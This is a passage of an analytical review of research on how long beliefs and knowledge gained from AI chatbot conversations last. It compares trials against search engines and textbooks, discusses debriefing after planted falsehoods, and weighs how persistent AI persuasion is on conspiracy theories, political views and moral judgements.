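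The choice of claims also adds uncertainty. A chatbot may mislead people about rinsing chicken but teach them the right temperature for cooking it. If its effect varies between claims with a standard deviation of 8 points, an estimate of its average effect across food-safety claims, based on ten of them, has a standard error of at least 8 ÷ √10, or about 2.5 points. Testing 40 claims would halve that minimum, but adding participants wouldn't reduce it.

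Trattner recommends using a statistical model that accounts for differences both between people and between claims, and simulating the study beforehand to decide how many of each to include. If researchers can test only a few claims, they should limit their conclusions to those claims.

### Why repeated conversations need very large samples

People often use a chatbot many times, so a study of a single conversation may understate its influence. But measuring how much a second conversation adds is much harder than measuring the effect of one, as Baum and colleagues found when they studied partisan news.

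In the first experiment, participants read an article supporting marijuana legalisation in the style of MSNBC, an article opposing it in the style of Fox News, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later, they read another. Researchers chose both articles at random for 1,194 people, which produced nine combinations with no more than 148 people in each. The 95% range for the effect of two Fox-style articles ran from −4.62 to 5.92 times the effect of one, so two articles might have had several times the influence of one, no influence or the opposite influence.

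Baum and colleagues then calculated how many people a better experiment would need, assuming effects as large as they had observed for Fox and a second article that adds as much as the first:

| Design | Groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of the three articles | 9 | 33,083 |
| Only the combinations needed to study Fox and MSNBC | 5 | 18,379 |
| Only the combinations needed to study Fox | 3 | 11,028 |

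Each design needs about 3,700 people per group to complete both sessions. Only two thirds of participants returned for the second session in the original experiment, so even the smallest design would require recruiting about 16,500 people. Baum and colleagues think a second article would probably add less than the first. If it added half as much, researchers would need four times as many people.

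Chatbot studies may need fewer participants, because a conversation can have a larger effect than a short article. If the effect were three times as large relative to the spread of answers, the three-group design would need about 1,200 people instead of 11,028. Researchers can also make a simpler comparison between people who have five conversations and people who have none. This shows the combined effect of the five conversations, but not whether the fifth added anything to the first four.

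### Correcting falsehoods that researchers planted

In the invented trial, the false belief came from chatbot and website errors that the researchers had not planted. If they had told the chatbot to recommend rinsing chicken, they would have had to tell participants promptly that the advice was wrong, because following it could make someone ill. Psychologists call this explanation, given at the end of a study, debriefing. It protects participants, but any later test would measure how well the correction lasts rather than how long the false belief lasts on its own.

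If the researchers had waited until the four-week test to correct the false belief, they would also have missed the 80 people in the AI group who never returned. If 30% of those people held the belief, the researchers would have left 24 of them misinformed.

*Debriefing works*, the Irish study of invented COVID-19 stories, tested whether correcting participants promptly has a lasting effect. The researchers showed participants each false story again, told them it was made up and gave them accurate information about its subject. They also explained the study's real purpose and asked for consent again, since they had not mentioned misinformation at the start. Too few studies give such specific corrections. The study cites a review in which fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers from the previous six years reported giving one.

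A week later, participants rated the false stories at 20.6 out of 100 for truthfulness, down from 28.9 before the correction. The rate of false memories fell from 12% to 7.25%, but the second figure includes stories that participants were seeing for the first time. For the stories they had already read, the rate averaged about 9%, which is a smaller improvement.

The hardest story to correct was that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had previously worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing personal data. After a second correction at the end of the follow-up, 21.6% of participants still believed it, compared with 5% to 7% for the other three stories. It had also been the most widely believed before any correction.

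The researchers were unwilling to leave anyone uncorrected during a pandemic, so they had no group that read the stories without a correction, and some of the decline in belief may be ordinary forgetting. They instead compared stories that participants had already read with new ones, but the correction had apparently made people warier of new stories too. Of the 4,228 people who completed the first session, 2,282 gave a valid email address and 1,738 completed the follow-up. People who resented having been deceived may have been less likely to return. The study is good evidence that average belief in most stories is low a week after a detailed correction, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline the correction caused.

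Costello and colleagues used a second AI conversation to correct false claims made in the first. Their consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read that the AI might have invented evidence, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a new copy of GPT-4o. This copy had the first AI's instructions and the transcript of the first conversation, and it rebutted each false claim.

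In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points during the misleading conversation and fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. In a later experiment, people whose first AI had argued against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their beliefs remained lower, so the correction doesn't seem to have made people reject whatever an AI had told them.

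These results show that a correction can reverse the damage on the same day. Participants gave their last rating right after learning that the AI had misled them, and the researchers didn't test them again. Corrected beliefs often drift back within a month, so a delayed test would measure whether the correction lasted and let researchers send another one to anyone who still believed the false claim.

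### Studying false beliefs without leaving people misinformed

Researchers can avoid planting falsehoods by studying errors that a chatbot makes in ordinary use. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot wrongly said in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been killed, because its training data ended before his death. Those were roughly 3% of the conversations in which the AI argued against a conspiracy theory. At that rate, researchers would need more than 9,000 conversations to find 320 with such an error. Chatbots also make more errors on some subjects than on others, so a fair comparison needs people who asked similar questions and received correct answers. And if researchers find an error that could hurt someone, they have a strong reason to tell that person, even though they didn't cause the error.

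Researchers can run a controlled experiment with harmless false claims. For example, a chatbot could give participants the wrong opening year for a small museum, and believing it for a month would not harm anyone. But people may forget such a claim sooner than health advice, or have less reason to check it, so the results might not apply to the errors that matter most.

A third option is to delay the correction, with an ethics committee's approval. *Debriefing works* suggests that future research do this for a comparison group. Researchers could plant a harmless false claim, then correct it the same day for a random half of participants and after the four-week test for the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how much the correction helped, and comparing the uncorrected half with people who never saw the claim would show how long the false belief lasts without correction. Everyone, including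 people who skip the later test, would need to receive the correction by a fixed date, so researchers would have to collect contact details before the conversation. Trattner warns against postponing a necessary correction just to protect the measurement, which rules out this design for unsafe advice such as rinsing raw chicken.

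## What trials comparing chatbots with search and textbooks found

A few trials have compared chatbots with search engines, textbooks or ordinary study and tested people again after a delay, with conflicting results. In one trial, students who learned with ChatGPT had an early lead but lost most of it within weeks. In another, ChatGPT users kept most of their lead for a week. In a trial with a 45-day delay, students who used ChatGPT did worse than those who had studied without AI. Nearly all of these trials scored correct answers instead of asking people what they believed, so they are only indirect evidence about whether beliefs last.

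### Early gains on knowledge tests

Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, tested 123 students learning about data privacy at a private university. After lectures, the students worked on three tasks in a computer lab, using ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or none of these. They first answered factual questions, such as which information the European Union's privacy law protects, then advised an imaginary company on its website, and finally checked a privacy notice against the law. After each task, they took a quiz without any tools.

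Three weeks after the last task, the students answered reworded questions on the same material, again unaided. These are the average scores out of 100 for the factual questions:

| Group | Right after the task | Delayed test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60.2 | 59.3 | −0.9 |
| E-textbook | 66.0 | 67.6 | +1.6 |
| Google | 79.1 | 67.8 | −11.3 |
| ChatGPT | 82.6 | 65.5 | −17.1 |

At first, the ChatGPT group was 16.6 points ahead of the textbook group. In the delayed test it was 2.1 points behind, but with so few students the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 points behind to 10 points ahead. Compared with students who had no tool, the ChatGPT group's lead shrank from 22.4 points to 6.2, a persistence ratio of 28%. The Google group's lead shrank from 18.9 points to 8.5, or 45%.

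Akgun and Toker conclude that the early advantage of ChatGPT and Google diminished over time, though it diminished much more on the factual questions than on the questions about applying the law. On the latter, the ChatGPT group led the group with no tool by 20.2 points at first and by 18.6 points in the delayed test, keeping about 92% of its lead. On the hardest task, no group did reliably better than another.

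Dropout may have made the textbook look more effective than it was, because the students who persevered with it may have been unusually diligent. Of the 152 students who agreed to take part, Akgun and Toker excluded 24 who didn't complete every task and five who broke the rules. That left 38 students in the ChatGPT group but only 25 in the textbook group. If the groups started out equal, with 38 students each, the textbook group lost a third of its members and the ChatGPT group lost none.

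The order of the tasks could also have narrowed the gap. The instructions for the last task listed the main requirements of the privacy law, and every group read them. Students who had learned little from the factual task could therefore have caught up before the delayed test.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain that lasted. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received a short introductory text. One group could also use AI, with ChatGPT already open on their computers, while the other could use Google and Wikipedia but no AI.

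The students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, 204 of them returned and answered ten new questions. The researchers hadn't told them to expect another test, and only 5% said they had looked up anything more about their topic.

On the first test, the group without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access to AI raised the score by 6.7 percentage points. A week later, the group without AI scored 49.5%, and the gain from AI was 5.1 points. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, so the persistence ratio is 76% in percentage points but 100% in standard deviations. The ratios differ because the first test had five questions and the second had ten, and scores vary less from student to student on a longer test. Either gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation.

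Cheating may explain some of the early gain. Students with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third of the AI group's advantage. If it explains a third, the real gain was about 4.5 points at first, and all of it remained a week later.

The group without AI may also have read some AI text, because the trial took place in spring 2025, when Google was already adding AI summaries to some of its results. An AI detector flagged 12.8% of the text in this group's essays, some of it probably by mistake. If these students did use AI, the trial probably understates AI's effect.

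Although the AI group scored better, students in both groups rated their own knowledge about the same, immediately after the session and a week later. People who had not used AI greatly overestimated its benefit, guessing that it would have raised their scores on the later test by about 25 points.

### Belief in psychology myths

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* measured belief directly. The researchers surveyed 375 participants on 16 misconceptions about psychology and picked the one each participant believed most, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Some participants then had a three-round conversation in which an AI argued against that misconception. Others read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest chatted with the AI about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

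The table shows average belief in the chosen misconception, from 0 to 100, among people who answered all four surveys:

| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argued against it | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

In the AI group, belief in the misconception fell by 39 points during the session and was still 34 points below its starting level two months later, so 88% of the change remained. Belief also fell by 14 points in the neutral group, where nobody had argued against the misconception. The gap between the two groups shrank from 33 points to 18, a persistence ratio of 55%. A study without the neutral group would have credited the AI with some change that would have happened anyway.

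The way the researchers chose the misconceptions probably explains much of the decline in the neutral group. People's ratings vary a little at random, so the highest of 16 ratings is likely to be too high, and the same person will tend to rate that statement lower the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The neutral group's average belief in the other misconceptions fell only from 44 to 43 over the two months, as this explanation would predict. But all the participants had written down their reasons for believing the chosen misconception, and some may have started to doubt it or looked it up.

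The comparison with the textbook avoids this problem, because both groups' ratings would have drifted down in the same way. Adjusted for initial beliefs, belief was lower in the AI group than in the textbook group by 9.8 points right after the session, 12.2 points after 10 days and 8.1 points after two months. The two-month difference was not statistically reliable, with a 95% range from 1.1 points in the textbook's favour to 17.3 in the AI's.

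The AI group's lead at two months was almost as large as its lead at the start, although the researchers describe the two groups as converging. The later estimate was less certain, which alone can make a difference lose statistical significance. The data are about equally consistent with a lasting lead and a fading one.

It is also unclear how much of the AI's lead came from having a conversation. The AI replied to each person's reasons and argued against the misconception openly, while the textbook passages addressed it only indirectly. A passage that stated the myth and explained why it was wrong might have done better. Dropout also differed by group, reaching 20% in the neutral group, 11% in the AI group and 8% in the textbook group by two months.

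The AI conversation had no detectable effect on belief in the other misconceptions. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, debunking one conspiracy theory also weakened belief in others. The researchers suggest that psychology myths are separate mistakes, whereas beliefs in conspiracy theories reinforce one another. If so, correcting a user on one fact will do little to change their other beliefs about the subject.

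### Trials in which the AI group did worse

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the rest could use search engines, books and course notes, but no AI. Forty-five days later, Barcaui invited the students back without saying why and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions.

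The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. Dropout could still have biased the result, even though the two groups returned at similar rates.

Barcaui argues that ChatGPT spared students the effort that makes knowledge last, and draws a steeper forgetting curve for the students who used it. But the students weren't tested when they finished preparing, so both curves start from an assumed score of 100%. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place. The trial measured only the delayed effect, so it can't provide a persistence ratio.

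Each student worked on one topic, but the test's questions came evenly from all the topics, so many questions must have been about topics that a student had only heard classmates present. Barcaui also didn't monitor whether the students in the other group really avoided AI.

Study time is the most obvious alternative explanation. Students with ChatGPT said they prepared for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours in the other group. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the difference in scores fell from 1.10 points to 0.65 but remained statistically significant.

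That adjustment estimates how the groups would have compared if everyone had studied for about 4.5 hours. The standard deviations Barcaui reports (1.0 and 1.2 hours) suggest that few students in either group studied for about that long, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. The reported figures are also inconsistent, because the averages and standard deviations for study time imply a test statistic of about 11, but the paper gives 4.92.

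Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, ran a larger trial with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England. The pupils studied two passages by using a chatbot to help them understand, taking notes, or doing both. Three days later, they understood and remembered more if they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than if they had used the chatbot alone. Most had nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

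The trial had no group that only read a passage, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed learning compared with reading alone. Kreijkes and colleagues left out that group because they could recruit only so many pupils and didn't want to tire them. They also assumed that doing almost anything with a text would work better than just reading it. That may be true of note-taking, but it's unclear whether it is true of using a chatbot, since pupils can rely on it instead of thinking for themselves.

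*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports a smaller trial that found no sign of harm. Fifty undergraduates took part in an essay-writing experiment and wrote again 14 days later without AI. Those who had used a language model during the learning phase scored 6.50 on average, and the others scored 6.23. The 95% range for the difference ran from 1.1 points worse to 1.6 points better for the language-model group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Essay scores also depend on writing skill, which makes them a weaker measure of remembered facts than a knowledge test.

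### Comparisons with no delay

Several other comparisons of chatbots with search took no measurements after the session ended. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) had 194 people use either a chatbot or a search engine to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against both before and after the research. Chatbot users added an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' explanations of their own positions were equally well reasoned. Chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the research, and search users about five and a half.

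Yu and Karatoprak Ersen contrast this with much larger experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants. People who learned from a language model developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. The advice they then gave was also shallower, and others were less likely to adopt it. These experiments measured what people could write after learning about a subject, not what they remembered weeks later. They also suggest that counting the arguments people list may miss large differences in how people understand them.

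Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one subject and Google for the other. The students spent up to ten minutes on each subject and wrote an essay about it immediately afterwards. Expert graders found no broad difference between the ChatGPT and Google essays, although a sample of 20 could reveal only a large one. The students could also consult their notes while writing, so the essays are weak evidence even of immediate memory.

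The most useful of these trials for studying belief is *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), which had 2,858 participants in Britain. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), participants rated their belief in true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these issues, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again.

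People came to believe true claims more and false claims less on the issues they had researched, by almost exactly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. The result held across different AI models and ways of prompting them. This is evidence against the fear that switching from search to chatbots leaves voters misinformed, at least when they look something up. People rated the claims for the second time right after the research session, so the result doesn't show which group's beliefs would have lasted longer.

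### Why the results conflict

| Trial | AI compared with | Delay | What the test measured | AI group's delayed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Note-taking | 3 days | Understanding and memory of a text | Worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Search and reading | 1 week | Facts and concepts | Better by 5.1 percentage points |
| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* | Working without AI | 2 weeks | Essay writing | No clear difference |
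| Akgun and Toker | Textbook, Google or no tool | At least 3 weeks | Recall | No clear difference |
| Akgun and Toker | Textbook, Google or no tool | At least 3 weeks | Application | Better than no tool by 18.6 points |
| Barcaui | Search, books and notes | 45 days | Concepts from all topics | Worse by 1.1 points out of 10 |
| *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* | Textbook passage or neutral chat | 2 months | Belief in one misconception | Belief 20 points lower than after neutral chat |

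The length of the delay doesn't explain the pattern. The AI group was behind after three days in the English schools and ahead after two months in the trial on psychology myths.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. On the privacy course's delayed recall test, the ChatGPT group scored 2.3 points below the Google group, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a gain larger than Middlebury's, so these two trials don't contradict each other. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Middlebury and Brazil, because their plausible ranges don't overlap.

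How well chatbots seem to help memory depends a good deal on what they are compared with. In Akgun and Toker's study, the ChatGPT group's delayed recall score was 6.2 points above the score of students with no tool and 2.1 points below that of students with a textbook. Note-taking is an even harder standard, because it makes people select and rephrase what they read, and psychologists already know that it helps memory. A chatbot can help less than note-taking and still be better than the way many people normally read.

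How people used the AI probably matters as much. Contractor and Reyes place their result alongside 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and find an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. For instance, high-school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it. An AI tutor that drew on the course textbook raised exam results by 0.34 standard deviations.

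The Middlebury conversation logs contain a similar contrast. About half of the students who used ChatGPT mainly asked it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work, for example by drafting the essay. The second kind of use improved the first essay by about half a standard deviation, but the improvement had vanished when students wrote without AI a week later. On the knowledge tests, the difference was less dramatic:

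| Main use of ChatGPT | Gain right after | Gain after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Doing the work | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of users kept around 60% of their gain, measured in standard deviations, but neither group's delayed gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. The students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic and might have learned more with any tool.

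The clearest difference between the Middlebury and Brazilian trials is time. Students at Middlebury had at most 35 minutes, and both groups used about 33. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. In Brazil, students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped much sooner. Contractor and Reyes note that their result measures learning per unit of time, and that students who use AI to finish early may learn less overall. Both results could therefore be correct for the situations studied. People outside a laboratory can usually stop when they have an answer, so the Brazilian arrangement is closer to ordinary use, despite the trial's other faults.

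Finally, the tests measured different things. ChatGPT users in the privacy course lost most of their lead on factual questions but almost none of it on questions about applying the facts, so either test alone would have been more misleading than both together. Contractor and Reyes say that the two other studies of retention they found, one on writing cover letters and one on programming, both reported gains of 0.41 standard deviations. Those tests came after a day and a week, and measured skills more than knowledge of facts. Their comparison doesn't include the Brazilian trial or the privacy course, so the evidence on retention is less favourable to AI than it suggests.

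### What correct answers can't show about belief

Counting correct answers doesn't separate people who have forgotten a fact from people who believe something false.

The arithmetic of multiple-choice tests shows how much this can hide. Suppose students know the answers to a share *k* of the questions, hold a false belief that matches one of the wrong options on a share *m*, and guess on the rest. With five options per question, as in Barcaui's test, their average score is:

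score = *k* + (1 − *k* − *m*) ÷ 5

The ChatGPT group scored 57.5%. Students would get that score if they knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest, without holding any false beliefs, or if they knew 57.5% and were firmly wrong about the rest. The ChatGPT group's lower score could therefore reflect more ignorance, more false beliefs or some mixture. A developer can deal with forgetting by encouraging people to review what they learned, but it has to deal with false beliefs by preventing or correcting errors.

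The same uncertainty applies to changes over time. When recall in the privacy course fell from 82.6 to 65.5, students may have forgotten what ChatGPT had told them, kept a distorted version of it, or returned to a mistaken idea they had held before the course. Scoring methods that separate ignorance from error could distinguish these cases, but they need confidence ratings or a "don't know" option.

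Researchers may be able to recover some of this from data they already have. Contractor and Reyes have the students' ChatGPT conversations as well as their multiple-choice answers. They could check whether students who chose a wrong option had read it in one of ChatGPT's replies, and whether students with AI chose it more often than students without AI. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the options, guessing would be the more likely explanation.

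A correct answer is also imperfect evidence of belief, because students can give the expected answer on a data privacy test without being convinced of it. This matters little for the definition of a cookie, which nobody has a reason to dispute, but more for subjects such as vaccines or learning styles, where a person may remember the official view and still reject it.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* avoids these problems by asking how strongly people believe each statement, but all 16 of its statements were false, so it can't show whether an AI conversation also helps people hold on to true beliefs. The British trials on political knowledge tested people on both true and false claims but did not follow them over time. A survey a month later would be a fairly simple addition. Each participant researched only two of the four issues, so their answers on the other two would show how much beliefs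 had drifted without any research. Comparing the chatbot and search groups would show whether what people learned from a chatbot lasted as well as what they learned by searching.

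## How long belief changes made by an AI last

In most studies that followed people for weeks after an AI conversation, researchers had told the AI to change participants' minds. In the two largest studies of political views, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the immediate effect remained after about a month. In a well-known experiment on conspiracy theories, almost all of the effect remained after two months. To judge whether these shares are large, we need to know how fast ordinary persuasion fades.

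### How fast ordinary persuasion fades

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 experiments that offer a useful comparison. In each one, people read or watched something political, such as a news story or an argument, gave their opinions, and answered the same questions again about 10 days later. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained, but the share varied widely between experiments. None of the effect remained for a question that framed gun control as a matter of either public safety or individual rights, while 93% remained for graphs of research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Coppock chose many of the experiments because earlier versions had produced large immediate effects, so the average describes effective messages.

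Coppock treats an opinion as a weighted sum of the things a person considers:

opinion = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* is a consideration, such as what a policy would cost, and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. A slogan or a leading question can increase the weight of a consideration people already had in mind, while new information adds a new consideration. Coppock expected the effect of extra weight to fade sooner than the effect of new information, and the averages were consistent with this. After 10 days, 18% of the effect remained for messages Coppock expected to fade, 34% for those in between and 58% for those Coppock expected to last.

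This support for the theory is weaker than it looks. A single experiment, which told people what most economists thought about five policies, carries about 85% of the weight in the 18% average. Coppock expected its effect to fade because the message mainly hints at the right answer, but acknowledges that it also gives people information. If the message counts as information, the averages become roughly 37% for messages expected to fade and 46% for those expected to last. Coppock also registered predictions in advance for only ten of the experiments, none of them in the group expected to last.

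Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, found that newspaper opinion pieces kept 52% of their effect after 10 days and 50% after 30, so almost all of the fading happened in the first 10 days. The paper describes the effects as equivalent to shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points. The online sample had 3,571 people, according to the corrected count in *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. The articles barely changed opinions on subjects they didn't discuss, which suggests that readers were responding to the arguments.

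The effects of other messages faded faster. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate messages with 2,588 people, 32% of the effect remained a week after a single message, compared with 83% after three messages. This advantage disappeared by eight weeks, when 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded.

Coppock found that messages with larger immediate effects did not retain a larger share of those effects over time. So even if an AI persuades people more than an article does, half of its effect may still fade within days.

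### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed, responding to their own reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still about as large two months later.

The 20% is the size of the drop in belief, not the share of the drop that lasted. If someone's belief falls from 80 to 64 and is still 64 two months later, the drop is 20%. If the comparison group's beliefs didn't change, the persistence ratio is 100%, more than double the average Coppock found after only 10 days.

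*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested whether an AI can also reduce these beliefs within days of an event, when few facts are available. The participants were 472 Americans with conspiratorial views about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 with such views about the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Google's Gemini argued with about half of them, for about seven minutes on average. Their belief in their own theory fell by about 7 points more than it did among people who chatted with the AI about cats and dogs, and by about 6 points more than among people who read a list of facts.

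The researchers later asked about different events, not the original theories, so the experiments can't provide a persistence ratio. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on one of Trump's properties, and 270 of the original believers answered questions about this second incident. The odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high in the AI group as in the comparison groups, and the result was similar for saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

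The Kirk experiment didn't repeat this result. A few weeks later, 872 people answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan. Conspiracy belief about the attack was only 0.5 points lower in the AI group, with a 95% range from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher. The researchers registered this follow-up in advance, unlike the one in the Trump experiment, and it had three times as many people, so it deserves more weight. But doubts about one theory may carry over only to similar events, and a second attempt on Trump's life resembles the first far more than a church attack resembles the killing of an activist.

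In the 2024 experiment, belief in other popular conspiracy theories fell by 2.5 points. It fell by a similar amount in the Kirk experiment, but that drop was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for dropout. By the carry-forward method, which gives only suggestive evidence, 12% of people's immediate change in belief about Kirk was still visible in their beliefs about the church attack.

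The researchers also looked for a sleeper effect, which would appear as a later difference between the groups that their immediate changes in belief didn't explain. They found no reliable sign of one. This is unsurprising, since the AI persuaded people from the start and no warning limited its influence. This result is also weak evidence against sleeper effects in general, because the later questions were about other beliefs.

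### Political opinions and votes

In the first of three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o argued for a position on a British political issue. A month later, 36% of one conversation's effect and 42% of another's remained, measured against people who had no persuasive conversation. Both shares are slightly below the 50% that Coppock found for opinion pieces after a month.

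GPT-4o was initially 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, or 2.9 percentage points. These figures imply that the conversation had an immediate effect of about 10 points, of which about 4 would remain after a month. A conversation can therefore have a larger lasting effect than a text even if its effect fades no more slowly.

Lin and colleagues had AI systems argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and 84% of them returned more than a month later. The paper's supplement gives three estimates of how much of the change in preference remained:

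| Method | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| Carry-forward among people who returned | 34% |
| Carry-forward, assuming no lasting change among people who didn't return | 25% |
| Comparison of the groups as assigned | 26% |

Only the last estimate relies fully on random assignment, and the later difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The lasting change was also small in absolute terms. Lin and colleagues estimate that the conversations' immediate effect accounted for a difference of 0.8 points out of 100 at the follow-up.

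The voting results show how unstable persistence ratios are when effects are this small. Right after the conversation, people who had heard the case for Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had heard the case for Trump. More than a month later, the gap was 3.0 points. The corresponding gap in support for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. The same conversations therefore produced persistence ratios of about 97% and 2%. The later estimates are uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction, so chance could explain much of the contrast.

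In simulations by Lin and colleagues, their carry-forward method detected lasting effects in 85% of cases, while a comparison of groups detected them in 41%. But the simulated people answered the first two surveys without random error, so the simulations couldn't reveal the bias that such error causes when real people rate their opinions.

### Policy and moral views

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for 18 weeks. A chatbot running on GPT-3.5 argued that the law should let people buy and sell kidneys, a policy many economists support. It used one of four kinds of argument, based on overall benefit, moral duty, emotion or a story. The control group wrote a paragraph about their own views.

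| Time | People | AI groups compared with control (*d*) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after | 632 | 0.42 | |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 | 62% |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 33% |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 31% |

The differences between the AI groups and the control group at 7 and 18 weeks could have been due to chance. Sheen bases the conclusion that attitudes stayed changed for 18 weeks on a statistically reliable rise in support within the AI groups, from 3.95 to 4.27 on a nine-point scale. That rise is relative to the same people's earlier attitudes, not to the control group.

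The table may also understate how much of the effect lasted. The thesis's test statistic and group sizes imply a *d* of about 0.18 at 18 weeks, not 0.13. Individual changes also varied more over 18 weeks (standard deviation about 2.1 points) than over a few minutes (about 1.5 points), which makes the later standardised effect smaller. Support in the AI groups rose by about 0.57 points on the scale at first, while the control group hardly changed. At 18 weeks, the AI groups had gained 0.36 points more than the control group, or around 60% of the initial rise. But the 95% range for that later difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the experiment can't rule out that the effect faded completely or that it lasted in full.

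Sheen reports that only stories still had an effect after seven weeks. People's attitudes had moved from where they started by 0.22 standard deviations with stories, 0.19 with arguments about overall benefit, 0.18 with appeals to emotion and 0.14 with arguments about moral duty. Only the change for stories was statistically significant, but the four kinds of argument didn't differ reliably from one another.

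In a second experiment, GPT-4o discussed either kidney sales or free trade with Americans, using arguments about what Democrats or Republicans think. Its effect compared with a control group fell from 0.36 to 0.13 standard deviations within a week, and the smaller effect could have been due to chance. People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more, but vividness explained only about 1% of the variation. Remembering the argument accurately made no difference, so people can keep a new opinion without remembering the case for it.

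*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect that grew over time. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They discussed four of them with a chatbot for five minutes each. Without saying so, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating each of the other four situations, participants chatted about neutral subjects instead.

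Two weeks later, 47 people rated the situations again:

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make judgements more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Make judgements stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction over the two weeks, but neither change was statistically reliable. Regression to the mean could also have produced this pattern. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, a rating that was unusually high or low by chance would later move in the chatbot's direction even without persuasion.

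The average rating of the control situations hardly changed, but it combined high and low ratings, which could have moved towards the middle and cancelled out. In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues looked only at control situations that participants had first rated above 5. These ratings fell significantly between the second and third tests, while ratings of the situations the chatbot had discussed did not. The chatbot's effect therefore shrank when measured against similar situations. Teng and colleagues take this analysis as evidence that the effect lasted, but it counts against their claim that the effect grew.

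The study supports an immediate effect on moral judgements, but provides little evidence about how much of it remains after two weeks. Participants' views on how much punishment people deserved also shifted overall right after the conversations, but that difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

### Judging new claims

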